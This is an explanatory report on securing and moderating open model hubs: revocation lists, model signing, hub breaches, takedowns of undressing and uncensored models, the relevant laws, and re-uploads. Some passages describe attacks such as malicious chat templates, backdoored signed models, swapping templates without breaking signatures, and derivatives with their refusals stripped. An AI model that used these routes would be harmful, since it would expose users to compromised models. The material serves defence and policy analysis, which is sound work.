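Software developers also learn about faults from advisories, which are public records that list a package, the affected versions, the fault and usually the version that fixes it. Python's advisories have identifiers beginning with PYSEC. Google's OSV database combines these with advisories for other languages in one format that programs can read. If an advisory proves mistaken, the maintainers of the database that published it can mark it as withdrawn, so that tools ignore it but the record remains.

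A scanner such as pip-audit or OSV-Scanner compares published advisories with the packages that a program uses, often by reading its lock file. A developer who runs it every night can learn about a fault in a package installed months earlier. An advisory can therefore reach people who already have the package, which a yank or a registry quarantine does not. It only helps those who run a scanner and act on its report.

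Scanning for bad models this way is harder because most programs have no list of the models they use. In the code that Nguyen and colleagues examined, developers commonly wrote the model's name directly into the call that loads it. A scanner would have to search the code for these names, and it would miss any name that the program reads from a settings file. Package advisories list names and version numbers, but a model advisory would have to list the hashes of the affected revisions, and the loading library would have to record the hash of every model it opens.

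### What a model loader would need

The most direct place for a warning is the loader, the program that opens the weights, such as Transformers or llama.cpp. A loader could check a shared revocation list, but no major loader is known to do so today.

The hub or another organisation publishes a signed status list. Each entry contains the hash of a file, or of a complete revision when the danger comes from a combination of files. It also gives the status (under investigation or confirmed as bad), the fault and what the user should do. Users need this advice because the file may have run many times before the loader refuses it.

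The signing keys should follow the pattern of The Update Framework. Three of five staff members have to sign each confirmed entry, and three have to sign to delete one. In an emergency, one person on duty can add an entry that lapses after 72 hours unless the others confirm it. An automated server renews the list's timestamp every few hours, and each timestamp is valid for 24 hours. Someone who stole the emergency key could block some good models for up to three days but couldn't remove a confirmed entry.

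The software checks the list at these points:

1. Before a download, the library asks the hub for the files' hashes and refuses any that are on the list.
2. After the download, it computes the hashes itself, in case the server sent something else, and stores them.
3. Before each load, the loader looks up the stored hashes in the latest list. It has to do this before it opens a pickle file or runs a chat template, because either could already run the attacker's instructions.
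4. While a server is running, it repeats the lookup once a day, because it may go months without reloading its model. It alerts the administrator if it finds a match.

Computing a hash means reading the whole file. At 1 gigabyte a second, a 40-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds, and models of more than a terabyte take over a quarter of an hour. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls this impractical at every stage of a model's use and proposes doing the work on graphics processors. It is faster to hash the file once and look up the stored value afterwards, which takes milliseconds. Hugging Face's cache already uses the SHA-256 hash as the filename of large files. A stored hash is reliable only if nobody can alter the file later, so a company should keep its models in read-only storage.

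### One load, a day after the revocation

Suppose a company's server downloads a GGUF file on Monday. On Thursday at 15:00 the hub revokes it because a researcher has found a malicious command in its chat template. The server restarts on Friday at 9:00 and has to load the model again. Its copy of the status list dates from Wednesday at 18:00, so it doesn't include the revocation.

If the server can reach the list, it downloads the new version, finds the file's hash and refuses to load the file. The administrator sees the reason and starts checking what the server did since Monday. If the server can't reach the list, its old copy doesn't help because it predates the revocation. The server still accepts the file until that copy expires. After that, the loader stops if it is set to fail closed and carries on if it is set to fail open.

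| Connection on Friday | Validity of the list | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Any | Refuses the file | Refuses the file |
| Down | 24 hours (expired on Thursday at 18:00) | Loads the file with a warning | Refuses it, along with every other model on the server |
| Down | 7 days (still valid) | Loads the file without a warning | Loads the file without a warning |

Failing closed therefore protects nobody during the list's period of validity. A shorter period closes the gap sooner, but then a shorter outage is enough to stop every server that fails closed. The administrator of such a server couldn't tell from the error whether the model was bad, only that its status was unknown.

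Failing closed is better when rH > (1 − r)C, where r is the chance that the file was revoked since the last valid list, H is the harm from loading a malicious file and C is the harm from refusing a good one. Düzgün's scan found about one malicious repository in 655,000. If r were that low, H would have to be about 655,000 times C for failing closed to be better. Failing open is therefore reasonable in most places for accidental outages.

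But an attacker can deliberately cause an outage, and then r is much higher, as with OCSP. A loader can reduce the problem by choosing whether to fail open or closed based on what each file can do. It could fail open for plain safetensors weights with a known chat template, and fail closed for pickle files, repositories with their own code, and models that control an agent with access to other systems. Failing closed would also be sensible for any file the server has never loaded, because no working product depends on it yet.

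Some machines are permanently offline, for example in a factory or a hospital network. Their administrators bring models in on a disk and can bring the latest status list the same way. The signature makes the list just as trustworthy on a disk as on the hub's website. The administrators would need to set a longer validity period and accept that warnings may reach these machines later.

### Revoking a key and revoking a file

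A publisher can sign a model with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can check the files without relying on the website that served them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main format for these signatures, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. In this format, one signature covers a list of the hashes of every file in the model's folder. Publishers can sign with ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a free service that issues short-lived certificates to users who log in with an existing account.

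The signature should cover the settings and the chat template as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers commonly sign only some of the files, and that templates often change afterwards. An attacker can then alter the template without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing all the files and checking the signatures whenever the model runs prevents that attack.

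A valid signature identifies a model's publisher but doesn't mean that the model is good. If someone later finds a backdoor in a model that an honest laboratory signed, the laboratory or the hub should revoke the hash of that revision. Withdrawing the laboratory's key instead would cast doubt on all its other models.

If a thief steals a publisher's signing key, the publisher has to revoke the key and not just individual files, because the thief can sign new files. Users then need to know which signatures came before the theft. The date inside a signature doesn't prove this, because the thief can backdate it. A public log that records each signature when it is made can establish the date, so users can keep using the older models.

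| What happened | What to revoke | Effect on the publisher's other models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a fault in one signed model | The hashes of the affected files | None |
| A thief steals a long-lived key | The key, from the date of the theft | Older signatures stay valid if a log proves their date |
| A thief logs in to the publisher's Sigstore account | The signatures made during the break-in, and the thief's access | None, once investigators have separated the thief's signatures from the others |

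Sigstore makes lost keys a smaller problem because each certificate expires quickly and the publisher doesn't store a long-lived key. Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, recommended Sigstore for this reason in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026). A thief who takes over the publisher's account can still sign in the publisher's name, but the publisher can detect this if somebody monitors the public log.

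Verification also requires the user to know whose signature to expect. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the publisher's identity and the login service that confirms it. The uploader of the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed it as "Open-OSS", and the signature would have exposed the imitation only to users who checked for OpenAI's identity.

### Adoption of model signing

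Some publishers and hubs now sign models routinely. Nvidia has signed all its own models in NGC, its software and model catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change (IBM's *Signature verification*). Kaggle, Google's data science platform, tried a design that requires no extra work from publishers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the site signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity, records the event in Sigstore's public log and displays the result, which users can check themselves.

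Signature checking in users' own software has made less progress. In July 2026 Maruseac described verification inside PyTorch and JAX, two libraries for building and running models, as a future possibility, and listed Ollama among the tools that still needed it. Until loaders check signatures automatically, most users will probably benefit from them only if the hub does the checking, which means trusting the hub.

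The working group is also preparing a second version of the format, which would put all the signed statements about a model in one file, including test results and a record of which model it was quantized from. One draft gave each statement its own line, but Maruseac noted that somebody could then delete a line. Deleting a good test result would hurt only the publisher. But if revocations were stored the same way, an attacker would delete them, so they belong in a separate list with an expiry date, from which readers can tell that something is missing.

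Quantized copies are a larger gap, because the signature covers the original weights and many people instead run a GGUF file made by a volunteer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained usable files. None of the 198 published enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file, because none listed the compiler and processor settings, which slightly affect the rounding.

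Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they could not reproduce any file of the most popular type. When they added just one compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight came out identical on a standard PC processor. Volunteers could therefore publish a signed record of their settings, and anyone could check that a copy comes from the signed original. The check would not catch a publisher who had prepared the original to misbehave when quantized, since an honest conversion would reproduce the fault. The copy also has a different hash from the original, so revoking the original's hash would not cover it, and the revocation list needs a separate entry for every altered version.

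### When the hub itself is compromised

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and checked that its container images and published software packages were clean. At the time, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

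The public models appear to have been unaffected, but outsiders largely have to trust the company on this. An intruder with more access could have replaced a model's weights and the hash shown beside them, given the new files a good grade or removed an entry from a revocation list. Every check that relies on the hub's own web pages would then have passed.

People should therefore be able to verify a grade or revocation without trusting the hub. Publishers would sign their models with keys that the hub doesn't have, and whoever runs the tests would sign each grade together with the hash of the file it applies to. The keys for confirmed revocations would stay offline, separate from the credentials the hub's services use every day. After a break-in, anyone with an old copy of these signed records could compare them with the files on the site. An intruder could still delete models or stop the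 hub from sending updates, but couldn't forge a grade or quietly mark a bad file as good.

Automatic signing at upload, as on Kaggle, gives weaker protection because the hub confirms the uploader's identity to Sigstore. An intruder who controlled the hub's login system could probably sign as any user. The public log would preserve evidence of this, but somebody would have to look for it. Large publishers can avoid this weakness by signing before they upload.

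### The danger of a remote veto

A loader that obeys a revocation list gives the company that keeps the list power over models on other people's computers. People often choose open-weight models because nobody can switch them off. The company could block a competitor's model, or stop thousands of products at once by mistake. A government could order the company to list models the government dislikes. This power is more troubling if the company also sells models, as Nvidia would if it completed its purchase of Hugging Face.

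Browser makers already have a similar power over websites, and most users accept it. But a website owner whose certificate has been revoked can normally get another within minutes, perhaps from a different authority. The owner of a blocked model can't get a new hash without changing the file, and the list-keeper could then block the new hash too.

The simplest protection is a local override, which lets the user or the company's administrator tell the loader to accept a particular hash despite the list. Researchers who study malware would need this anyway. The setting should apply to one file at a time, because people who turn off all checks tend to leave them off. The repository must also be unable to change the setting. The fake Privacy Filter persuaded people to run a script, and a similar page could just as easily ask them to disable a check.

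Users could also choose among several list-keepers, such as a hub, a security company and a public agency. The Update Framework supports this, since it keeps the keys of different repositories separate and lets the application decide what to do when they disagree. A loader could refuse a file if two of three lists contain it. A single list-keeper that was corrupt, hacked or under political pressure then couldn't block a good model by listing it or keep a bad one in use by leaving it out.

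Waiting for a second list to confirm a report delays the response to real malware, and both lists might have copied the same mistaken report. The loader can reduce the harm from the delay by using different rules for new and existing models. An entry on one list would be enough to block a download, because the user doesn't depend on the model yet. Blocking a model that already works would require entries on both lists, and until then the loader would show a warning.

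Public logs would guard against secret abuse of the lists. Each list-keeper would have to record its entries in a log that anyone can read and nobody can alter without detection, and loaders would ignore any entry missing from the log. A company or government then couldn't send one user a different list to block a particular model, and the makers of blocked models could see who had listed their models and why. The log wouldn't prevent unjust entries, but it would give people the evidence to contest them or choose another list.

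Basing the loader's response on the reason attached to each entry can limit the power further. By default, a loader could refuse files that attack the user's computer, but only show a notice when a licence has changed or a publisher has withdrawn an old version. A model that a hub removed because of what it can do should also get only a notice, unless the user chooses a stricter rule. Otherwise, a company that decided not to host a model would also be deciding that nobody may run it.

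## Removing models for what they can do

Removing a working model because of what people might do with it is more contentious than removing malware. The hub needs a rule about use, and somebody has to apply it to a file of model weights.

### Content and tools

Social media companies mostly moderate content. A moderator decides whether a post breaks a rule, and software blocks later copies of the posts the moderator removes. This works because the offending material is in the post itself.

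A model only partly fits this approach because, as Gorwa and Veale point out, it is a tool as well as a container of content, and the harm a tool does depends on the person using it. The hub therefore has to predict what people will do with the model as well as find out what is in the file.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) found user posts on Hugging Face comparing undressing services, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The posts scored each service on how well it preserved the person's face. A moderator can read a plain-text post like these and decide in a minute. Hugging Face also hosts image models that repaint part of a photo. The same model can remove a stranger from a holiday picture or remove the stranger's clothes, and its weights don't show which use the maker had in mind.

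The maker of a general-purpose model may have had no particular use in mind. Reviewers can run the model, but they learn only how it responds to the prompts they try. Almost any capable model will do something harmful, because harmful tasks take the same skills as legitimate ones. For example, a language model that can write a convincing letter from a bank can also write a phishing email.

Narrow models are easier to judge. An adapter trained on pictures of one actress, for use with a pornographic image generator, has hardly any purpose other than making pornographic images of her, and the filename often makes this clear. A hub could therefore judge an artifact by what it adds to the model it came from, which in this case is a real woman's likeness. An uncensored model is a derivative that no longer refuses harmful requests. It mostly provides knowledge that the original already contained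 but would not give out, and it is harder to decide whether removing those refusals is reason enough to withdraw a model.

Gorwa and Veale describe the industry's attempts so far, including licences that forbid certain uses, access restrictions and automated moderation. They consider these practices important but limited. A licence, for example, does little to stop someone who doesn't intend to obey it.

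### Hugging Face's rules and responses

Hugging Face rewrote its content policy in June 2023, a year after the argument over GPT-4chan. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the core value. Consent applies both to what visitors see and to how the site's content represents people. Focusing on consent lets the company prohibit fake nudes of real people without prohibiting nudity, but inspecting a model file cannot establish whether the person depicted consented.

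The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, last captured it on 21 October 2026 and had recorded no changes. The policy prohibits sexual content that lacks explicit consent, all sexual content involving minors, and content that promotes hate speech or discrimination. It also prohibits content designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content intended to generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, the company also reserves the right to act outside these categories if developments in AI create new risks.

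These prohibitions depend largely on design or consent, but one clause depends on capability. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this clause as a duty of Australian users.

Hugging Face has several responses short of removal. In 2023, its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explained that staff judged each case separately, looking at where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. For a high-risk model, they would consider making it less visible, asking the owner to gate it or make it private, or disabling it. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the current policy, whose list of measures is explicitly incomplete. That list omits gating and private repositories but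 adds an audience tag, limits on interactions, and the suspension or termination of accounts.

| Response | Effect on a visitor to the page | Effect on a program that fetches the model by name |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the owner for changes | None until the owner agrees | None until the owner changes the files |
| Unranking | The model no longer appears prominently in the trending list and feeds | None |
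| "Not for all audiences" tag | A warning appears until the visitor clicks "View Content" | None |
| Gating | The visitor has to log in and accept conditions | The program needs the login of a user with access |
| Disabling access | A notice replaces the files | The download fails |

Unranking and the audience tag protect people from content they don't want to see, but they hardly affect someone who already knows the name of the tool they want. Suspending an account is the broadest response, because the owner loses access to everything in it, including models that nobody complained about.

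### Reports and appeals

Complaints about what a model can do go through the same public threads as malware reports. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the reasons a user can give for a report: ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other. The company wants owners to answer complaints directly, which works well for a dispute over a misleading model card.

A public discussion is a bad place for a woman to report an adapter trained on her face. She would confirm to everyone who follows the repository that the adapter depicts her, and tell its owner that she had found it. She can email the company's safety team instead, but the reporting button leads to a public discussion.

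An owner who disagrees with a decision can email the legal department with arguments and evidence. Hugging Face promises to review the complaint and respond, but sets no deadline. The owner can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. ConductAtlas points out that the policy has no notice period for suspensions and no criteria for when the company will escalate to a suspension.

Everyone else learns very little. On the page for *Undress_AI*, a Space that Hugging Face disabled, the company states that the content violates its content policy and links to the whole policy, without naming the clause.

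### GPT-4chan and the singing presidents

In 2022, Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan and then blocked it, with no written rule to cite for either decision. The restriction resembles the intermediate responses that the company later listed in its newsletter. The chief executive at least gave his view in public, so users could argue with it.

A case in late 2023 tested the new policy. Users had uploaded models that imitated the voice of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the hub removed several, including two that Gorwa and Veale had documented, while models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice stayed online. A co-founder of the company removed one of the models himself, explaining that making models for "political purposes" broke the underlying software's terms and that Hugging Face prohibited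 impersonation without consent.

Both reasons apply equally to the Biden models. The evidence doesn't show that Hugging Face was trying to please the Chinese government, though the suspicion was natural because China had blocked the site some weeks earlier, which the company called "regrettable". A hub that waits for complaints will remove whatever people complain about, and somebody may have reported Xi's models and not Biden's. The result is the same for the people whose models were removed, but a published reason for each removal would have let outsiders distinguish between the two explanations.

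Depending on complaints also leaves clear violations online, even though the policy makes them "subject to immediate action". In July 2025, reporters found thousands of models of real people on the hub, many intended for pornography. Users had moved them there after Civitai banned such models under pressure from payment processors. The models' names and descriptions made their purpose clear, but they were still up more than a week after the first press report, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. When Transformer sent a list of addresses, the company removed some of the models but not all, and did not ban the people who had uploaded most of them. A spokesperson asked the public to report anything else they found.

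### Apps that undress people

Bouchaud and Semenzin work for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. Their 2026 study of the applications in Hugging Face's Spaces had three parts.

In June they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They used a language model to check the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video for any moderation the author had added. About 3 per cent of these Spaces checked the output, typically with a ready-made detector of explicit images, and none checked the user's prompt or photo.

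They then gave each of the nine leading models behind the hub's image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to make the person topless. Seven complied. Because the requests involved no tricks, any user could have got the same result.

For a week, the researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual and which returned an error message to every request. Of the 1,081 distinct requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those (about 655) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo. Of the people targeted, 95 per cent were women, and 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests concerned a minor.

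The researchers consider the 73 per cent a lower bound, which may be too confident. Every request failed, so people may have tried again in different words. Each new wording counted as another request, and the researchers logged no accounts that could link the repeats to one person. The figure covers requests on a few Spaces in one week, so it doesn't measure how many people wanted fake nudes. But even if it is several times too high, undressing people would still be a common use of an ordinary-looking photo editor.

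The seven models that complied are harder to assess. Making a nude image of an adult who agreed to it is legal in many places, and the report doesn't object to erotic material. The models' ability to make such images didn't break any rule. Making one is a violation when the person in the photo hasn't agreed, which the model can't detect.

Hugging Face runs Spaces on its own machines, so it could require a check on every image before the user sees it, which it cannot do for downloaded weights. The model would stay available to people who restore old pictures. In an August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics reported building a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images. A hub could use a tool like this to decide which Spaces need an output check, but using it to delete models would remove most of the good image editors.

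### Uncensored models and the hacking label

In July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). One was a derivative of GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and its name advertised it for offensive hacking. Hugging Face took it down in early October.

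A second derivative of GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed online. It had the same name without the words about offensive hacking, and users had to accept conditions to get the files. Its author stated that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests in tests. Models from other accounts with hacking in their names or descriptions also stayed online. The makers of one claimed to have tested it on generating ransomware and programs that record a victim's typing. The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

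Part of the difficulty is that the policy prohibits models *designed* to gain unauthorised access, and a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for any particular purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for making uncensored models, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". If a model's name is the best evidence of what it was designed for, the rule penalises authors who describe their models frankly.

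In September, Anthropic found that the original GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The derivative's hacking skill therefore came from Z.ai's model, which nobody has proposed to remove, and its changes mainly stopped the model from refusing. Anyone who wants to reduce the total skill available to attackers would have to object to the original.

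Refusals still matter, because a criminal with little training gets nothing from a capable model that refuses. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from distributing the modified models to everybody without restriction.

### What the law requires

Most legal duties on hubs concern particular images or copied works, and only a few apply to a model because of what it can do.

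Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a site avoids liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. The uploader can send a counter-notice. Hugging Face then informs the claimant, who has 14 US business days to take legal action. If the claimant doesn't sue, the law calls for the site to restore the material. A mistaken claim can therefore keep material offline for almost three weeks.

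A copyright takedown notice can clearly cover a repository that contains somebody else's code or dataset. It is less clear whether a model's weights can be an infringing copy of the works used in training. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled that a language model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training pictures. Neither ruling binds US courts. Copyright law also provides no grounds for removing a dangerous model that doesn't infringe copyright.

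The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since 17 February 2024. Anyone can notify a host of illegal content, which includes any stored information that breaks EU or national law. Model weights could qualify, but only if another law makes them illegal. When a host restricts content, it must send the uploader a statement of reasons that gives the facts, the law or term of service it relied on, and the ways to appeal.

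This duty covers demotion as well as removals under the host's own rules. If Hugging Face drops an EU uploader's legal model from its rankings, it normally owes the uploader an explanation. Platforms must also send these explanations to a public database run by the European Commission, though visitors to the model's page may see only a bare notice.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The rule covers a preview picture on a model card but not the adapter that made it, because the adapter is not an image. A victim could therefore have every sample removed while the adapter stayed online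 and people used it to make new ones.

The EU has moved against the tools themselves. Its ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that it treats providers and users differently. Users break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Providers break it in either of two situations:

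- They offer a system that is intended to produce the material.
- They offer a system that foreseeably and reproducibly does so, and have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

Adding the second situation lets the EU avoid much of the argument about what a maker intended. A photo editor that undresses people at the first plain request could break the ban even if its maker only wanted to restore old pictures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists measures that would help, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting how people use it. Only the first two affect the weights, so they are the main ones that still work after a download.

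Under the regulation's introduction, a provider's duty to correct the problem when somebody gets around its safeguards depends on what is reasonable for that system, including whether it was an open-source release. Providers should also protect against circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. This suggests that a laboratory would not be responsible every time a stranger retrains its model, though anyone who offers the altered version as a system could also be a provider.

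It is unsettled whether the ban covers a file of weights or an adapter, because it applies to AI systems and the EU's AI Act generally treats a model as one component of a system. A Space is much easier to classify because it is a working application, but its provider is probably the person who built it. Hugging Face's own duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, once somebody notifies the company. The Commission has published draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

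Enforcement has started with larger companies. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. Providers can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still reachable that day, according to a think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator.

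An Australian industry standard, in force since December 2024, is aimed more directly at hubs. It covers some services that distribute generative models as well as those that run them, which probably explains the Australian clause in Hugging Face's policy.

| Law | Does it reach an image? | Does it reach a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright notices | Yes, if it copies a protected work | Yes for copied files, but courts disagree about whether weights contain copies of training works |
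| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, if it is illegal | Yes, if another law makes it illegal, and removing a legal model still requires reasons |
| US Take It Down Act | Yes, within 48 hours | No |
| EU ban on undressing systems | No, other laws cover sharing the images | Yes for a working application, unclear for weights or an adapter alone |
| Australian industry standard | Yes, for child abuse and pro-terror material | Yes, through duties on some services that distribute models |

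None of these laws clearly requires a hub to remove an uncensored language model. For now, Hugging Face decides for itself how to treat those models.

### Whether hubs should remove them

People who favour removal don't need to show that it stops everyone. Most would-be abusers have little skill or patience, and a free tool that works at the first click attracts people who would never set one up themselves. The requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin collected support this argument for Spaces, but less well for weights, because anyone who downloads a large language model and gets it running already has some skill and the hardware.

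People without the hardware to run a model can also use a hosted service. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers a version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards through a web browser. In September 2026 the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Taking the weights off Hugging Face would not close that service, though it might make similar services harder to start.

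Another, simpler argument for removal is that no one is entitled to a hub's help. Hugging Face stores a model's files, lists them in its search results and pays for some of the computing. It can stop doing this for a model advertised for ransomware without forbidding anyone to own the model.

The best argument against removal is that defenders need the same models as attackers. A company has to simulate an attack to find out whether its network would survive one, and an ordinary model may refuse to help. Abliteration.ai's co-founder wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Some security firms find uncensored models useful for such tests, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Safety researchers also study what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, and a small university group benefits more from a ready-made uncensored model than a well-funded criminal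 does.

Experts disagree about removal. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain why models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". The disagreement is largely about how many attackers a removal would stop and how many defenders it would hinder, and apparently nobody has measured either number. Without them, gating seems a reasonable compromise for models with a plausible defensive use, provided that the hub or the owner checks who is asking, since requiring users only to click to accept conditions doesn't keep anyone out.

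The complaint about opaque and uneven enforcement is valid whichever side is right about the benefits. Hugging Face could treat its uncensored models consistently despite their number. At two hours each, one person could review all 6,500 in about six and a half years, or a team of seven in about a year. Many are also near-copies that a reviewer could handle together.

The company could also publish the clause and the evidence behind each removal. That might have been embarrassing in the GLM-5.3 case. If staff acted because of the words in the model's name, saying so would have shown other uploaders that they could avoid removal by choosing a blander name. Removals should rely on evidence that remains useful after uploaders learn what it is, such as a comparison with the parent model or a test of what the derivative does when prompted.

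## What survives a takedown: mirrors, re-uploads and derivatives

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would no longer host models made to imitate real people. It attributed the ban partly to new AI laws in the US and Europe and partly to pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 221,304 adapters on Civitai in January 2025, of which 33,804 (15.27 per cent) carried the site's label for models of real people. After the ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models.

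Users had begun organising on Discord earlier that month, when Civitai hinted at changes to its rules. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the deletions, and the archivists used that time to download models and upload them to Hugging Face. In July 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them there, about a tenth of the number deleted. The reporter took Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, which included each file's SHA-256 hash, and looked up the models in an index that the archivists had built. Other copies may be in private collections or on sites that nobody checked.

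Many of the copies had names like "Test model", so a woman who searched Hugging Face for her name would not have found the adapter that imitated her. But their hashes still matched those of the deleted files, so the archivists had uploaded the same files. Hugging Face uses the same type of hash and could have compared its files with the list of deleted ones, but nothing in the press reports suggests that it did.

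Hugging Face removed only some of the models after the press reports. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that in June 2026 most of the main uploaders still had accounts, although some or all of their files were gone. By then the company had removed one model that sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, but the site still hosted many similar tools, including more than a dozen from one user for making fake nudes of people in and around politics.

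The notice period probably helped the archivists. A hub that plans to delete harmful models could block downloads on the day it announces the decision and let owners request their own files privately. Owners would have to wait for their files, but strangers couldn't copy the whole collection before the deletion.

### Copies across eight hubs

The broadest measurement of this kind of copying comes from *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, September 2026), a study of text-to-image models. The team looked for models whose makers openly advertise them for uses that hubs prohibit. It combined everything that any of seven hubs prohibits or restricts into ten categories, including sexual content, real people's likenesses and copyright infringement. It then searched those hubs, and an archive site that publishes no rules, for 99 keywords. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify whether each result belonged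 in a category, based on its description and sample pictures.

The team counted 23,947 models, treating every version and every copy on another hub as a separate model. Of these, 10,678 were on Civitai and 8,318 were on the archive site, which mostly lists models and links to files stored elsewhere.

Of these models, 9,760 (40.76 per cent) were copied or listed from another hub. That figure is high largely because everything on the archive site comes from somewhere else. On the other seven hubs, only 1,442 of 15,629 models, or about 9 per cent, were mirrors.

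Civitai had banned 997 of the archive's 8,318 models (11.99 per cent), but people could still reach them through the archive. Calculating the share of all banned models that survive would require a list of everything Civitai removed.

Of the study's models created in April 2025, 62 per cent were on the archive, and 79 per cent of those arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content and safety. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. Somebody had copied existing models to the archive, while the makers kept uploading to Civitai.

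The study's keyword search misses models whose descriptions avoid the keywords, so its total is probably too low. When people checked a sample of 500 models, they found that about 12 per cent of the categories GPT-5 had assigned were wrong. The study covers only image models, so its percentages may not apply to language models.

Many of the 23,947 models may not have broken the rules of the site that hosted them. The largest group, 17,499 models, covers sexualised poses and props. Only three of the seven hubs restrict this content, and neither Civitai nor Hugging Face is among them.

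*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) also reports that many deleted models were still in circulation. The researchers followed a 4chan board where users ask each other for fake nudes of real people. They collected 80,366 posts over 41 days and found working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as explicit. Nearly all the links (98.7 per cent) led to one archive, which the researchers chose not to name. Of the models shared through it, 63.0 per cent had disappeared from their original hub at least once but were still available. This figure doesn't measure the survival rate of deleted models either, because the researchers counted only working links, and people have little reason to post dead ones.

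### Recognising a copy

The simplest way to find a copy is to compare hashes. This is fast, almost never matches two different files, and finds a re-upload even if it has been renamed. But Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TensorDex* that changing a single byte produces a different hash. The test therefore misses a copy of the same weights saved in another format.

A hub can do better by hashing each tensor separately. A tensor is one block of weights, such as a single matrix in one layer, and a large model has hundreds of them. Some storage systems already hash tensors to avoid storing the same block twice. If someone retrains only a few layers, the hashes of all the other tensors still match. A test of whether one model descends from another can measure how similar their weights are, even if none are identical.

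| What someone did to the model | Hash of the whole file | Hash of each tensor | Test of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded it under a new name | Matches | All match | Finds the parent |
| Saved it in another format at the same precision | Fails | All match | Finds the parent |
| Retrained a few layers | Fails | Most match | Finds the parent |
| Retrained every layer | Fails | Few or none match | Usually finds the parent |
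| Quantized it | Fails | Few or none match | Usually finds the parent |
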